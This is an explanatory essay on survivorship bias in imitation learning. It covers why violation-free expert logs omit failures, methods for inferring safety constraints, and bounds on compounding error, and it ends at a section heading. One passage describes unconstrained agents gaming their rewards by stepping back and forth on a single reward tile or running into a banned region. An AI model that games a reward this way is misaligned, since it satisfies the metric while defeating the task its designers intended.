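# Survivorship bias in expert demonstrations: what imitation learning misses when the expert never fails

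## What a careful expert's record contains and leaves out

Imitation learning is machine learning in which a system learns a task from records of someone who already does it well. Engineers use it when good behaviour is easier to show than to write down, as in driving, intensive care or running a chemical plant. The expert is the person, or sometimes the existing control program, that supplies the records. A demonstration is one recorded sequence of the expert's observations and actions, and a log is a large collection of such sequences from ordinary work. The aim is to learn a policy, which is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. A policy learned from demonstrations is called an imitator.

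A careful expert's record rarely contains examples of trouble. In the extreme case, the expert never breaches a safety limit, and the data are violation-free. This is a good safety record but poor training data, because it contains thousands of examples of caution and none of the failures that caution is meant to prevent.

### Copying as supervised learning

Behavioural cloning is the most direct route from a log to a policy. It treats each recorded observation as a question and the expert's action as the right answer, and fits a model to the answers. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, breaks the demonstrations up into M separate pairs of observation and action and defines the training loss as an average over them:

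$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell\big(a_j,\ \pi_\theta(o_j)\big)$$

Here o_j is the j-th recorded observation, a_j is the expert's action, and π_θ is the policy, with adjustable numbers θ (usually the weights of a neural network). The function ℓ is a penalty for disagreement between the policy and the expert. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, the penalty is usually the squared difference, so if the expert steered 2 degrees and the policy proposes 5, the penalty is 9. For a choice among separate options, the policy outputs a probability for each, and the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave the expert's choice. That penalty is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1. Training repeatedly takes a small random batch of observation-action pairs and shifts θ in the direction that lowers the average penalty.

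This formula doesn't include outcomes, so a three-degree steering error adds 9 to the loss whether the car is in an empty car park or beside a cliff. The sum also includes only recorded observations, so training covers the states in the demonstrations but not those that the policy's own errors bring about. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) attribute this limitation to every variant of the method. Two policies that agree on every recorded observation therefore have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere. A network's behaviour in unrecorded states depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

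### Failures deleted and failures that never happened

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from the cases that got through a selection while overlooking those that did not. The usual example is Abraham Wald, a statistician in a wartime research group at Columbia University. As the story goes, he told the American military to armour its bombers where the returning planes had no holes, because planes hit there had not come back. Popular versions embellish this. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found no advice about armour in Wald's memoranda, though a later note by a colleague, W. Allen Wallis, supports the core of the reasoning. In one worked example from the memoranda, reprinted as Wald (1980), *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, 400 planes fly, 380 return, and 320 of those have no hits. If every hit is equally dangerous,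 the hits on the other 60 imply that each hit had about a 15% chance of bringing a plane down.

That calculation works only because somebody had counted the planes that took off. The damage records left out the 20 lost bombers, but Wald knew how many there were and could reason backwards from that number. A close counterpart in machine learning is the success filter, which is any step that removes failed runs before training and so creates survivorship bias in the strict sense. For example, the behavioural-cloning baseline in *Reinforced Sequential Decision-Making for Sepsis Treatment* (2024) learned to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, only from the records of patients who survived.

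*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that keeping only successful runs has become a standard way to train language-model agents. This filtering makes sense because a model that trains on failed runs learns to repeat their errors. *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (2026) describes a similar practice in robotics, where operators inevitably make mistakes in some demonstrations, but many models learn only from the successful ones.

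The filter discards many sound steps along with the errors. A manual check of 20 failed runs in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* found that no more than 24% of the steps were mistakes. *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (2025) notes that the runs that pass come disproportionately from easy tasks, so the agent remains unfamiliar with hard ones throughout training. Some teams have loosened the filter in response. The training recipe for *AREX-2* (2026), an agent for long research tasks, selects runs by their final score and deliberately keeps those with failed rounds and abandoned approaches in the middle. The agent sees the failures as context, but the training loss applies only to the steps that moved the solution forward.

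A sufficiently competent expert produces no failures, so there are none to filter out. The data therefore have missing support, meaning they lack the states or actions that the expert's skill avoids. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that the people who record driving data resolve most conflicts before they escalate, so even the risky encounters that appear in a log almost always end safely. The paper calls this survivorship bias, which is a convenient but looser use of the term, since on this account crashes are missing because the drivers braked in time, not because anyone discarded the footage.

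Filtered-out failures and missing support need different remedies. An engineer who has filtered out failures can restore them from the archive. RoboMIND, a robot data set that Gao and colleagues describe, includes failures from the start, with 5,000 real ones, each labelled with its cause, alongside 107,000 recorded trajectories. Where support is missing, the archive has no examples to restore. A correction like Wald's won't work either, because it needs a count of the lost planes and there is no equivalent count here. Somebody has to produce the dangerous case, simulate it, or supply the knowledge in another form.

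Both mechanisms can also act on the same data. MimicGen, another system in the survey by Gao and colleagues, turned roughly 200 human demonstrations into more than 50,000 by adapting them to new object positions, executing the results and keeping the successes. Gao and colleagues object that this filter favours behaviour that was already feasible. That bias adds to the one already in the human demonstrations, which leave out whatever the demonstrators avoided.

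### Consequences, recoveries and reasons

A record without failures doesn't show what happens after a bad action, why the expert avoided it, or how to recover from a mistake. This is true whether someone deleted the failures or the expert never had any.

A careful expert's record leaves out the consequences of mistakes. Footage of a driver who always brakes in time doesn't show what happens when a driver brakes late. This gap is most damaging to models built to predict outcomes. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports that 10,000 recorded rows of robot walking contained no falls, and that simulators trained on them almost never predicted one. An imitator doesn't predict outcomes, but the gap affects it too, because it has no recorded outcomes to help it tell a harmless unfamiliar action from a ruinous one.

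Recoveries are scarce because they can only follow mistakes, and a careful expert makes few. A driver who keeps to the middle of the lane never demonstrates how to get back from the edge of the road. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that work by typing commands, notes that failed installations, version conflicts and dead-end repairs show how to recover more directly than the final successful commands do, and that keeping only successful attempts can remove those episodes. The imitator needs recovery skills more than the expert does, because its own small errors carry it into states that the training data do not cover, a mismatch known as covariate shift.

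It is harder to notice that the reasons for caution are missing, because the cautious actions are all recorded. A log of a nurse's doses or a driver's speeds shows what the person did, but not which alternatives they believed were dangerous and which merely untidy. Sometimes the expert also acted on information that never reached the log, such as a smell of burning or a telephone call. An imitator may then reproduce the behaviour on the wrong basis, which works as well as the right one while conditions stay the same. One form of this is causal confusion, in which the imitator relies on a recorded cue that accompanies the expert's action without causing it.

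### Two explanations for one tank

Suppose an operator in a chemical plant keeps a tank between 55% and 65% full. Gas leaves the top for a compressor, and a safety trip (an automatic shutdown) acts at 90%. In years of logs, the level never passes 75%. A newcomer who studied the logs could explain the operator's habit in at least two ways. High levels might flood the compressor, or 60% might give the best product, for example because the heating coils work most evenly at that depth.

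Suppose a blocked outlet raises the level by one percentage point a minute, and the operator may need up to 25 minutes to clear it. An operator who fears for the compressor must then stay at or below 65%, so that a blockage can't push the level past 90%. The operator also stays fairly close to 65%, because liquid in the tank keeps the next unit supplied. In this example, the worst blockage in the log lasted ten minutes and raised the level from 65% to 75%.

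An operator who cares about the product aims at 60% and tolerates five points either way. The same ten-minute blockage also raises this operator's tank to 75%. Both operators open the outlet valve further when the level passes 65% and close it a little when the level drops below 55%. The two explanations therefore predict the same log. Policies built on them would have the same loss in the formula above, and another ten years of similar shifts would not show which explanation is correct.

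Then demand rises, and the plant runs at twice the flow. A blocked outlet now raises the level by two points a minute, or 50 points in 25 minutes, so the highest safe level falls from 65% to 40%. The operator who fears flooding lowers the tank to 40% and accepts a small reserve. The operator who is thinking of the product stays at 60%, where a blockage would trip the plant after 15 minutes, ten minutes before anyone can count on having cleared it. In a busy week, that operator might even fill the tank to 80%, accepting a slightly worse product to hold more stock, and a blockage would then trip the plant after five minutes.

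An imitator trained on the log might do any of these things, and the engineer can't tell which from its loss. A single recorded shift at high demand, or one remark from the operator, would probably have settled the question.

### What a clean record proves

A long log without violations is still evidence about risk, and the "rule of three" is a standard way to quantify it. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons who reported no complications of this rule. If an event has not happened in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. With a true rate of p per case, the chance of n clean cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

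For an expert with no violations in 3,000 shifts, the limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1% per shift. At three shifts a day, this record covers about 2.7 years, and a rate just under 0.1% would still allow roughly one violation a year. The rule assumes that shifts are independent and alike, which is doubtful in a plant where one upset can span several shifts.

The limit applies only to the expert. The imitator has worked no shifts, so its n is zero and the rule gives it no limit. It would need 3,000 clean shifts of its own to get the same figure.

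A policy can fail far more often than the demonstrator it imitates. For *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) recorded 225 demonstrations in which a person steered a small robot arm to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket. The arm moved every time, so the rule of three puts the demonstrator's rate of never starting below 3/225, or about 1.3%. Cowling then trained several kinds of policy on up to 200 of the demonstrations. One of them, Diffusion Policy, never left its resting position in 96% of its runs, and succeeded in 3 of 110. This was partly because the recordings began with a pause before the first movement. Matched versions of the policy succeeded in 2 of 40 runs when trained with the pause and in 34 of 70 when trained without it.

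The usual check before deployment would have missed the problem. Cowling set aside 25 of the demonstrations to test how closely each policy matched the person's actions, and the version that hardly ever moved had the lowest error. That ranking is not entirely fair, since the scores for different policies covered different numbers of steps. Two other policies, SmolVLA and π0.5, can be compared directly. After training on 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but they succeeded in 38% and 73% of runs. Nearly all of the difference in success came from runs in which the arm never started. No set of held-out demonstrations could have exposed that failure, because the demonstrator always moved.

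## Inferring what the expert avoided from what never happens

Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to infer why the expert acted as they did, which behavioural cloning does not attempt. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy to collect as much reward as possible, where the reward is a number that scores each state or action. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward that the behaviour maximises. If an engineer could recover the expert's goals and limits from a violation-free log, a policy could respect those limits in situations that the log doesn't contain.

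Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that many reward functions usually fit the same observed behavior. A reward of zero everywhere fits any log, because no action gains or loses anything and every policy is therefore optimal. They called this problem degeneracy and used rules of thumb to choose among the rewards. One was to pick the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. Another, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, was to prefer rewards that are zero in all but a few states. These rules select one reward, but nothing in the log shows that it is the expert's.

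### A limit or a price

Safety adds a second unknown, the constraint, which is a rule that forbids certain states or actions whatever the reward. Suppose a van driver gains one point for each km/h of speed, and the log shows a steady 100 km/h on every open road. The driver may be obeying a limit of 100, or there may be no limit and each km/h above 100 uses fuel worth two points. Either way, 100 is the best speed. The two explanations predict different speeds only when a delivery is urgent and each km/h is worth three points. Then a driver who was saving fuel would speed up, while one obeying the limit would stay at 100.

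*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations. Researchers therefore generally assume they know the reward, and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the rest of the behaviour. For example, a van driver who never exceeds a certain speed may be obeying a limit or saving fuel. Someone who knows that the driver doesn't pay for fuel can infer the limit.

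Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) used this logic in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. Their method samples trajectories (complete sequences of states and actions) that would have scored better than the expert's on the task objective. It treats each one as unsafe, on the assumption that a competent expert would have taken it unless something ruled it out.

### How much an empty region proves

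Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into probabilities. They assume an expert who usually, but not always, picks a good trajectory. Without constraints, the probability of a trajectory ξ is

$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\xi'} e^{R(\xi')}$$

where R(ξ) is its total reward and Z is the sum of e^R over every possible trajectory, which makes the probabilities add up to one. One extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely.

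Now forbid a region C. Every trajectory that enters C drops to probability zero, and the sum shrinks to Z(C), which covers only the trajectories that remain. Let p be the chance that an agent without the constraint would have entered C. The remaining trajectories then held a share 1 − p of the original sum, so Z(C) = (1 − p)Z, and each of them becomes more likely by a factor of 1/(1 − p). For N independent demonstrations that all stay out of C, the likelihood of the data rises by

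$$\frac{P(\text{data with } C \text{ forbidden})}{P(\text{data with no constraint})} = \left(\frac{1}{1-p}\right)^{N}$$

Let p be the probability that an agent with no constraint would enter the region in a single demonstration. That agent would stay out in all N demonstrations with probability (1 − p)^N, so if the expert never enters, the evidence favors a constraint against entering by a factor of 1/(1 − p)^N. With p = 0.3 and N = 10, the factor is about 35. With p = 0.001 and the same ten demonstrations, it is about 1.01, which is almost no evidence, and reaching 35 would take about 3,565 demonstrations. The rule of three also rests on (1 − p)^N, so for small p a factor of 20 takes roughly 3/p demonstrations.

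The value of p depends on the reward. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a cartoon in which two bridges lead to a goal and a lion sits on the shorter one. Suppose the short route earns −4 and the long one −5. An agent that doesn't know about the lion takes the short route with probability 0.73, so ten demonstrations over the long bridge favour the constraint by a factor of about 500,000. If the lion is instead on a bridge whose route earns −10, while the expert's earns −5, the same agent would go that way less than 1% of the time, and ten demonstrations favour the constraint by a factor of only 1.07. Avoidance is informative only where the expert had something to gain by entering, even if the expert fears both lions equally.

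Even a factor of 35 doesn't settle whether a constraint exists, because it multiplies the engineer's prior odds. If those odds were 100 to 1 against the constraint, its probability rises to only about 26%. Scobee and Sastry initially assume that all candidate constraints are equally plausible, so the likelihood alone determines their ranking.

A demonstration that enters C rules the constraint out, because its probability under the constraint is zero. The method therefore needs a log with no violations. But forbidding another unvisited region never makes the data less likely, because the factor is never below one. If a broad constraint removes 99% of the probability but still allows all ten demonstrations, its factor is 100^10, or 10^20. Without some limit on the search, the best-scoring constraint forbids everything the expert didn't do.

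Scobee and Sastry limit this inference by adding one simple constraint at a time. Each round bans the state, action or feature that would remove the most probability from the paths still allowed, and the search stops when another ban barely improves the fit. In a test on a nine-by-nine grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, every constraint the method selected was real, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right of the start, so hardly any agent would have made that move even if it were allowed.

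The researchers also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The method detected an obstacle in the middle of the space but missed some of its cells and wrongly marked three others. The researchers had first derived the reward from recordings of people crossing the same floor without the obstacle, but few engineers have recordings of their experts from before the hazard existed.

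### Learned constraints that forbid too much

A search through individual cells isn't practical for a robot whose state consists of a hundred continuous numbers. Anwar and colleagues replaced it with a neural network that scores each state and action from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (allowed). This approach is called inverse constrained reinforcement learning, and its training alternates between two steps:

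1. A policy practises in a simulator, collecting as much of the known reward as it can while avoiding whatever the network currently forbids.
2. An update raises the network's scores along the expert's trajectories and lowers them along the policy's.

The two changes tend to cancel where both the expert and the policy go, so the score falls mainly where only the policy goes. In the next round, the policy has to find another way to earn its reward. A further term pulls all scores towards 1 to keep the set of forbidden actions small.

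In one test, an agent was meant to drive around a track and earned 3 points each time it moved onto a marked tile. Without the constraint, an agent stepped back and forth on one tile instead. In two other tests, simulated robots earned reward for covering distance, and the experimenters banned positions more than 3 units behind the origin. Running backwards was easier than running forwards, so an unconstrained robot could earn reward more easily by entering the banned area. With the learned constraints, the agents matched the expert's performance in all three tests. A variant of GAIL, an established imitation-learning method, did equally well.

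The two methods gave different results when the researchers transferred the constraints from a four-legged robot to two other machines, a simple point-like robot with a different task and the same four-legged robot with two legs disabled. Only the new method's constraint allowed both machines to perform at the expert's level. With the GAIL variant's constraint, they committed no violations but earned less reward than agents trained to ignore constraints. Anwar and colleagues conclude that this constraint forbade too much, a problem that a count of violations alone would not have revealed.

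Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, attribute overly broad constraints to learning from a single task. A learner that explores a little will eventually visit every state it can reach, while an expert with one goal visits only a few of them. The easiest way to distinguish the learner from the expert is to forbid every state the expert didn't visit. Demonstrations of several tasks help if the same safety rule applies to all of them. For example, a kitchen robot shouldn't break plates whether it is making toast or washing up, but demonstrations of making toast show that the route to the toaster is allowed during washing-up too.

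Extra tasks help because an expert who enters a region during one task shows that it isn't off limits in any of them. A new goal can also make a previously useless shortcut attractive, which raises p for the region it crosses. For the same reason, a recorded shift at high demand could have shown which of the two explanations of the plant operator's tank was right.

Kim and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated maze with ten tasks, each a different combination of start and goal. The learner could walk through the walls and had to infer from the demonstrations that it shouldn't. A network trained on one task inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training ten separate networks and combining their outputs didn't work either. One network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the walls, and its policies matched the experts in reward and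 safety.

Recovering a constraint exactly takes far more than ten tasks. Kim and colleagues prove that it is possible with as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, provided no policy is a mixture of the others. For a grid with 81 cells and eight possible moves, that is 648 policies. Each expert must also give up some reward to stay within the constraint, the same condition as in the bridge example.

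They regard exact recovery as too strong a goal and prove a weaker guarantee. If training tasks are drawn at random from the same source as future ones, policies learned from enough of them will be nearly as safe as the experts on average. But a sample of ordinary work may leave out emergencies, and a policy that is safe on average can still fail in one. If the expert is still available, an engineer can choose the tasks instead. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a method that sets the start and goal of each new demonstration so that the expert's route reduces the remaining uncertainty about the constraint.

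### Working from safe data alone

Anwar and colleagues' method needs a simulator in which the policy can practise. They suggest learning from logs alone as future work, and mention plant controllers as a case where even a basic simulator is hard to build. ICSDICE learns from fixed data, but its data include runs by policies that may have broken the constraint. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) presents a later method that infers the constraint from safe demonstrations only.

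The method first trains a model on the expert's recorded transitions to predict the next state from the current state and action. It then randomly alters the actions in a short stretch of a demonstration and uses the model to predict where they would have led. If the altered stretch has a higher predicted reward than the expert's own actions, including an estimate of the reward still to come, a neural network learns to mark it as unsafe. Zhang and colleagues prove that this inference is correct when the expert's behaviour is the best that the constraint allows and the predictions are exact, though neither condition holds perfectly in practice.

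They first tried an easier problem, in which they knew the form of the constraint and had to find only one number. They used a related method that checks which value would make the expert's behaviour optimal. With a single demonstration, it placed the boundary for one simulated robot at −2.98, where the true value was −3. For another robot with the same true boundary, it estimated −2.05, which forbids almost a full unit of safe ground.

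Zhang and colleagues then tested the main method on finding obstacles of unknown shape in four mazes. They scored each map by dividing the area shared by the true and predicted unsafe regions by the total area the two regions cover, so a perfect map scores 1. Their method averaged 0.707, while ICSDICE averaged 0.425 despite having extra data. In a maze with a disk-shaped obstacle, a planner using the learned map still spent 8% of its time steps in violation, compared with none when it used the true map.

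On five simulated robot tasks, the new method inferred the constraint from 50,000 expert transitions, while ICSDICE also had 200,000 transitions from less careful policies. Policies trained with the new constraints had between 34.6% and 96.8% fewer violations. The largest reduction was for a four-legged robot, whose average fell from 87.5 to 2.8 violating steps per 1,000-step episode. Its return, or total reward, also fell, from 1,257 to 1,130. On two of the other tasks, both safety and return improved.

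These are large gains for a method trained without examples of violations, but all of them come from simulation. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the prediction model is least reliable away from the demonstrations, where the altered actions lead, because it learned from the expert's transitions.

### When nobody knows the reward

All of these methods use an assumed reward to predict what the expert would have done without the constraint. If the reward is wrong, p is wrong too. From the same log, an engineer who assumes that the plant operator wants as much stock as possible will infer a ban on high tank levels, while one who assumes that a level of 60% gives the best product will infer no ban. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) objects that the approach requires a clean separation between task and safety, whereas people's preferences may reflect an unknown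 mixture of aims.

Inferring the reward first doesn't solve this. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves that in some settings, every reward ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could return has an optimal policy that breaks the constraints. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds that unless the engineer restricts the form of the reward, the inferred reward may fail under new constraints and slightly different dynamics (the way actions change the state).

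Lindner and colleagues propose a method that needs no reward, only safe demonstrations from people with different goals. Suppose the hidden rule limits the average time per trip that a driver spends too close to other cars. One safe driver averages two seconds and another averages six. A policy that copies each of them on half its trips averages four, so it must also be within the limit, whatever the limit is. The method allows any such mixture of the demonstrated policies and forbids everything else.

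Lindner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no set of policies larger than the mixtures of demonstrated behaviour is guaranteed to be safe. For any policy outside the mixtures, some combination of rewards and constraints makes every expert's behaviour optimal and that policy unsafe. Kim and colleagues reply that a learner confined to these mixtures can't generalise meaningfully and may do very badly on a new task. Both are right, and the choice depends on how far the engineer trusts the assumed reward. Lindner and colleagues also show that the performance lost by keeping to the mixtures disappears as demonstrations accumulate, if the experts act optimally and future goals resemble theirs.

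*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes another method that doesn't require identifying the constraint. The method, SafeQIL, caps its estimates of future reward in states unlike those in the demonstrations, so the policy is less likely to enter them, whether or not they are dangerous.

### The point of no return

Even with the right reward and plenty of tasks, the inferred constraint may not be the one the expert had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the states in which failure has happened from the larger set in which it has become inevitable. A competent expert stays out of both, because entering the second leads to the first. Qadri and colleagues prove that the best policies are the same whether an expert avoids only the failure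 states or the whole larger set, so safe demonstrations can't show which constraint the expert had in mind. At best, the methods recover the larger set.

A safety system should act before a crash becomes unavoidable, so this is useful as long as the machine stays the same. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) learns functions that can serve as safety filters, building on Kim and colleagues' method.

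But the larger set depends on the machine. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, needs 40 metres to stop. If a wall blocks the road and there is no room to swerve, a careful driver at that speed stays at least 40 metres away, so the inferred constraint begins there. A loaded lorry that slows by only 4 metres per second every second needs 50 metres. The car's constraint would allow the lorry to travel at 20 metres per second when it is 45 metres from the wall, but it would hit the wall at about 6 metres per second even with the brakes fully on.

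## How small errors grow outside the demonstrated states

Small errors can carry a policy into dangerous states even when those states are known. Suppose a cloned driving policy steers half a degree too far to the right. The car is now slightly closer to the kerb than any recorded driver came, so the policy chooses its next action from an observation unlike those it trained on. That choice is more likely to be wrong, and a second error takes the car further from the recorded states. The policy's own errors thus cause covariate shift, and the resulting growth in total error is called compounding error. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, warn that it can end in catastrophic failure.

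### The T²ε bound

Suppose a task lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 (nothing wrong) and 1 (the worst outcome). Let ε be the imitator's error rate, meaning how often it chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic bound, which two of them had proved earlier:

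$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Here J(π) is the imitator's expected total cost and J(π*) is the expert's. One way to derive the bound is to follow the imitator up to its first error. Until then it has done what the expert would have done, so it is still in the expert's states and has added no cost. After the error the demonstrations guarantee nothing, so assume the worst and charge 1 for every remaining step. If ε_t is the error rate at step t, the expected extra cost is at most

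$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\ \le\ T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\ =\ T^2\varepsilon$$

because the ε_t average to ε and therefore add up to Tε.

Suppose an imitator errs with probability ε = 0.001 at each step of a task with T = 100 steps, and the expert's cost is zero. If each error adds a cost of 1 for that step only, the expected total cost is Tε, or 0.1. If the first error is irreversible, as when a car goes over a cliff, every later step also has a cost of 1, and the expected total is the sum of 1 − 0.999^t for t = 1 to 100, which is about 4.9 out of a possible 100. Doubling the length of the task doubles the first total to 0.2 but nearly quadruples the second, to 18.8.

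The bound itself is 10 because it covers the case where all the errors come at the start. An imitator with a 10% chance of error on the first step and no chance afterwards also averages 0.1% per step, and if that first error is irreversible, its expected cost is exactly 10.

The error rate ε in this bound is measured on the expert's states. Ross and colleagues prove a second bound, uTε, in which ε is the error rate averaged over the imitator's own states. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the proof, the expert starts in control of every step, and the imitator takes over one more step at a time. Each handover adds at most u times the chance that the two disagree at that step, so all T handovers add at most uTε. On a wide, empty road u is small, but beside a cliff it can be as large as T, and the second bound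 is then no better than the first.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) blurs this distinction by restating the T²ε bound with an error rate on the imitator's own states. The inequality still holds, since u can't exceed T, but it no longer describes the problem an engineer faces, because held-out demonstrations can only be used to measure the error rate on the expert's states. A policy that is wrong 0.1% of the time on those states might be wrong half the time near the kerb without any sign of it in the log.

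### Three regimes

Spencer and colleagues connect the two error rates through the density ratio, which is how often the imitator is in a state divided by how often the expert is. If the ratio never exceeds C, the imitator is in each state at most C times as often as the expert, so its error rate on its own states is at most Cε. Substituting this into the second bound gives an extra cost of at most uTCε.

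For example, suppose a driver spends 0.1% of the time at the edge of the lane and the imitator spends 2% there. If we treat the edge as a single state, the ratio is 20. If no other state has a higher ratio and u is 1, the numbers above give a bound of 2 instead of 10. A more careful driver might spend only 0.001% of the time at the edge, which raises the ratio to 2,000 and the new bound to 200. That is worse than the old bound and exceeds the task's maximum total cost. The guarantee for the imitator keeps weakening as the driver gets more careful, and the ratio is infinite if the driver never goes near the edge.

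Spencer and colleagues use the ratio to separate three regimes:

- In the easy regime, the imitator can represent the expert's policy exactly. With enough data its error rate falls to zero, and it never leaves the expert's states.
- In the "Goldilocks" regime, some error is unavoidable, but the expert has at least occasionally visited every state the imitator will reach. The old demonstrations and a simulator are then enough to bring the extra cost down to order Tε.
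- In the hard regime, some error is unavoidable and the imitator reaches states that the expert never visited. Only further access to the expert, as in DAgger, can avoid growth of order T²ε in the worst case.

An imitator trained on a violation-free log is in the hard regime if any of its errors lead to states the expert never visited. Spencer and colleagues speculate that the Goldilocks regime is common in real applications, but this seems least likely where experts are most careful. They also found that the standard benchmarks of the time belonged to the easy regime, and that plain behavioural cloning performed well on them. Good results on those benchmarks are therefore little evidence that an imitator can safely run a plant or drive on a motorway.

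### When a longer task costs nothing extra

Two imitators with the same average error rate can carry very different risks. On 100-step tasks with an error rate of 0.1%, one might disagree with the expert at one step in each of 10% of the demonstrations, while the other disagrees at every step of one demonstration in a thousand. If one early error can make every later step wrong, the first imitator averages up to 10 wrong steps per run and the second only 0.1.

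Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, use this difference to improve on the classic result. They study cloning with the log loss, the penalty based on the probability that the policy gave the expert's choice. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and the engineer chooses from a finite set Π of policies that includes the expert's. With n demonstrations, the imitator's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

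$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ, where total reward lies between 0 and R. The length of the task doesn't appear. With a million candidate policies, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, about 14,000 demonstrations guarantee a shortfall below 0.01, whether each one lasts 100 steps or 10,000.

The proof uses whole runs instead of single steps. Two policies follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree at some point in a run is the same whichever one is in control. Training with the log loss keeps that chance small on the expert's runs, so it is equally small on the imitator's.

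The shortfall can still depend on the length of the task. If every step earns its own reward, R grows with T, and the shortfall grows in proportion to T rather than T². If the policy has separate parameters for each step, the set Π also grows with T, and the shortfall can again grow with T². Foster and colleagues tested the favourable case with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, using experts trained by reinforcement learning. Longer tasks didn't increase the imitator's shortfall in either.

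Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, asking the expert for more labels during training can't improve on this result. But the guarantee requires the expert's policy to be among the candidate policies. An operator who reacts to a smell of burning may follow a policy that no function of the logged readings can match. They leave a thorough study of such cases to later work.

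### Continuous actions

An imitator can often match the expert exactly when choosing among separate options, but when it must choose a continuous value, such as a steering angle, it will almost always be slightly off. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that such errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system, where disturbances die out by themselves. The result applies to any method that learns only from the expert's data and produces a smooth policy with one fixed action for each state.

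The proof relies on two systems that look identical in the demonstrations but need different corrections. A small version of the idea has two quantities, x and y, and two controls, u and v:

$$x_{t+1} = \pm 1.5\,x_t + y_t + u_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = -0.75\,x_t + v_t$$

The sign is plus in the first system and minus in the second. With both controls at zero, either system settles after a disturbance, because a change in x alters y, which then pushes x back. The expert sets u to −y, which cancels that push, and adds a correction of −1.5x in the first system or +1.5x in the second. The expert's rule for v is the same in both. If x starts at 0, the expert keeps it there exactly, so the correction is always zero and the two sets of demonstrations are the same.

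An imitator has to copy u = −y, which removes the natural push, so it must guess a correction, kx. At each step, x is multiplied by 1.5 + k in the first system and by −1.5 + k in the second. These factors differ by 3, so for any k, at least one has a magnitude of 1.5 or more. In that system, an error of 0.001 in x grows to at least 3.3 in 20 steps. Leaving both controls at zero would be safe in either system, but it would not imitate the expert.

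Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a hard case of this kind, in which errors compounded badly under ordinary cloning. A policy that did nothing made larger errors at first, but they didn't accumulate, and it ended up performing better than every learned policy. They also prove that if the system itself may be unstable, no method can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case without further interaction.

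They also prove that simple behavioural cloning has only limited compounding error if the expert's data are spread widely enough around the usual path and the expert's own smooth control keeps the system stable. In the example, a few records in which x had drifted to 0.1 would show the right correction. A less steady expert would have produced such records by accident, and an engineer can collect them by disturbing the system.

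Other remedies change the form of the policy. Action chunking, in which a policy commits to several actions at once, reduces the growth, though *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) shows that some growth remains. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) round continuous actions to a discrete set of values. They prove that the rounding errors grow only polynomially with the length of the task if the system is stable and the policy meets a smoothness condition.

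These theorems describe worst cases, and compounding errors can do less harm in practice. In the robotics experiments in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), they had a large effect only with the smallest data set, which contained 100 demonstrations. The extent to which the expert's actions depended on earlier events mattered more than compounding errors.

### Reweighting the existing data

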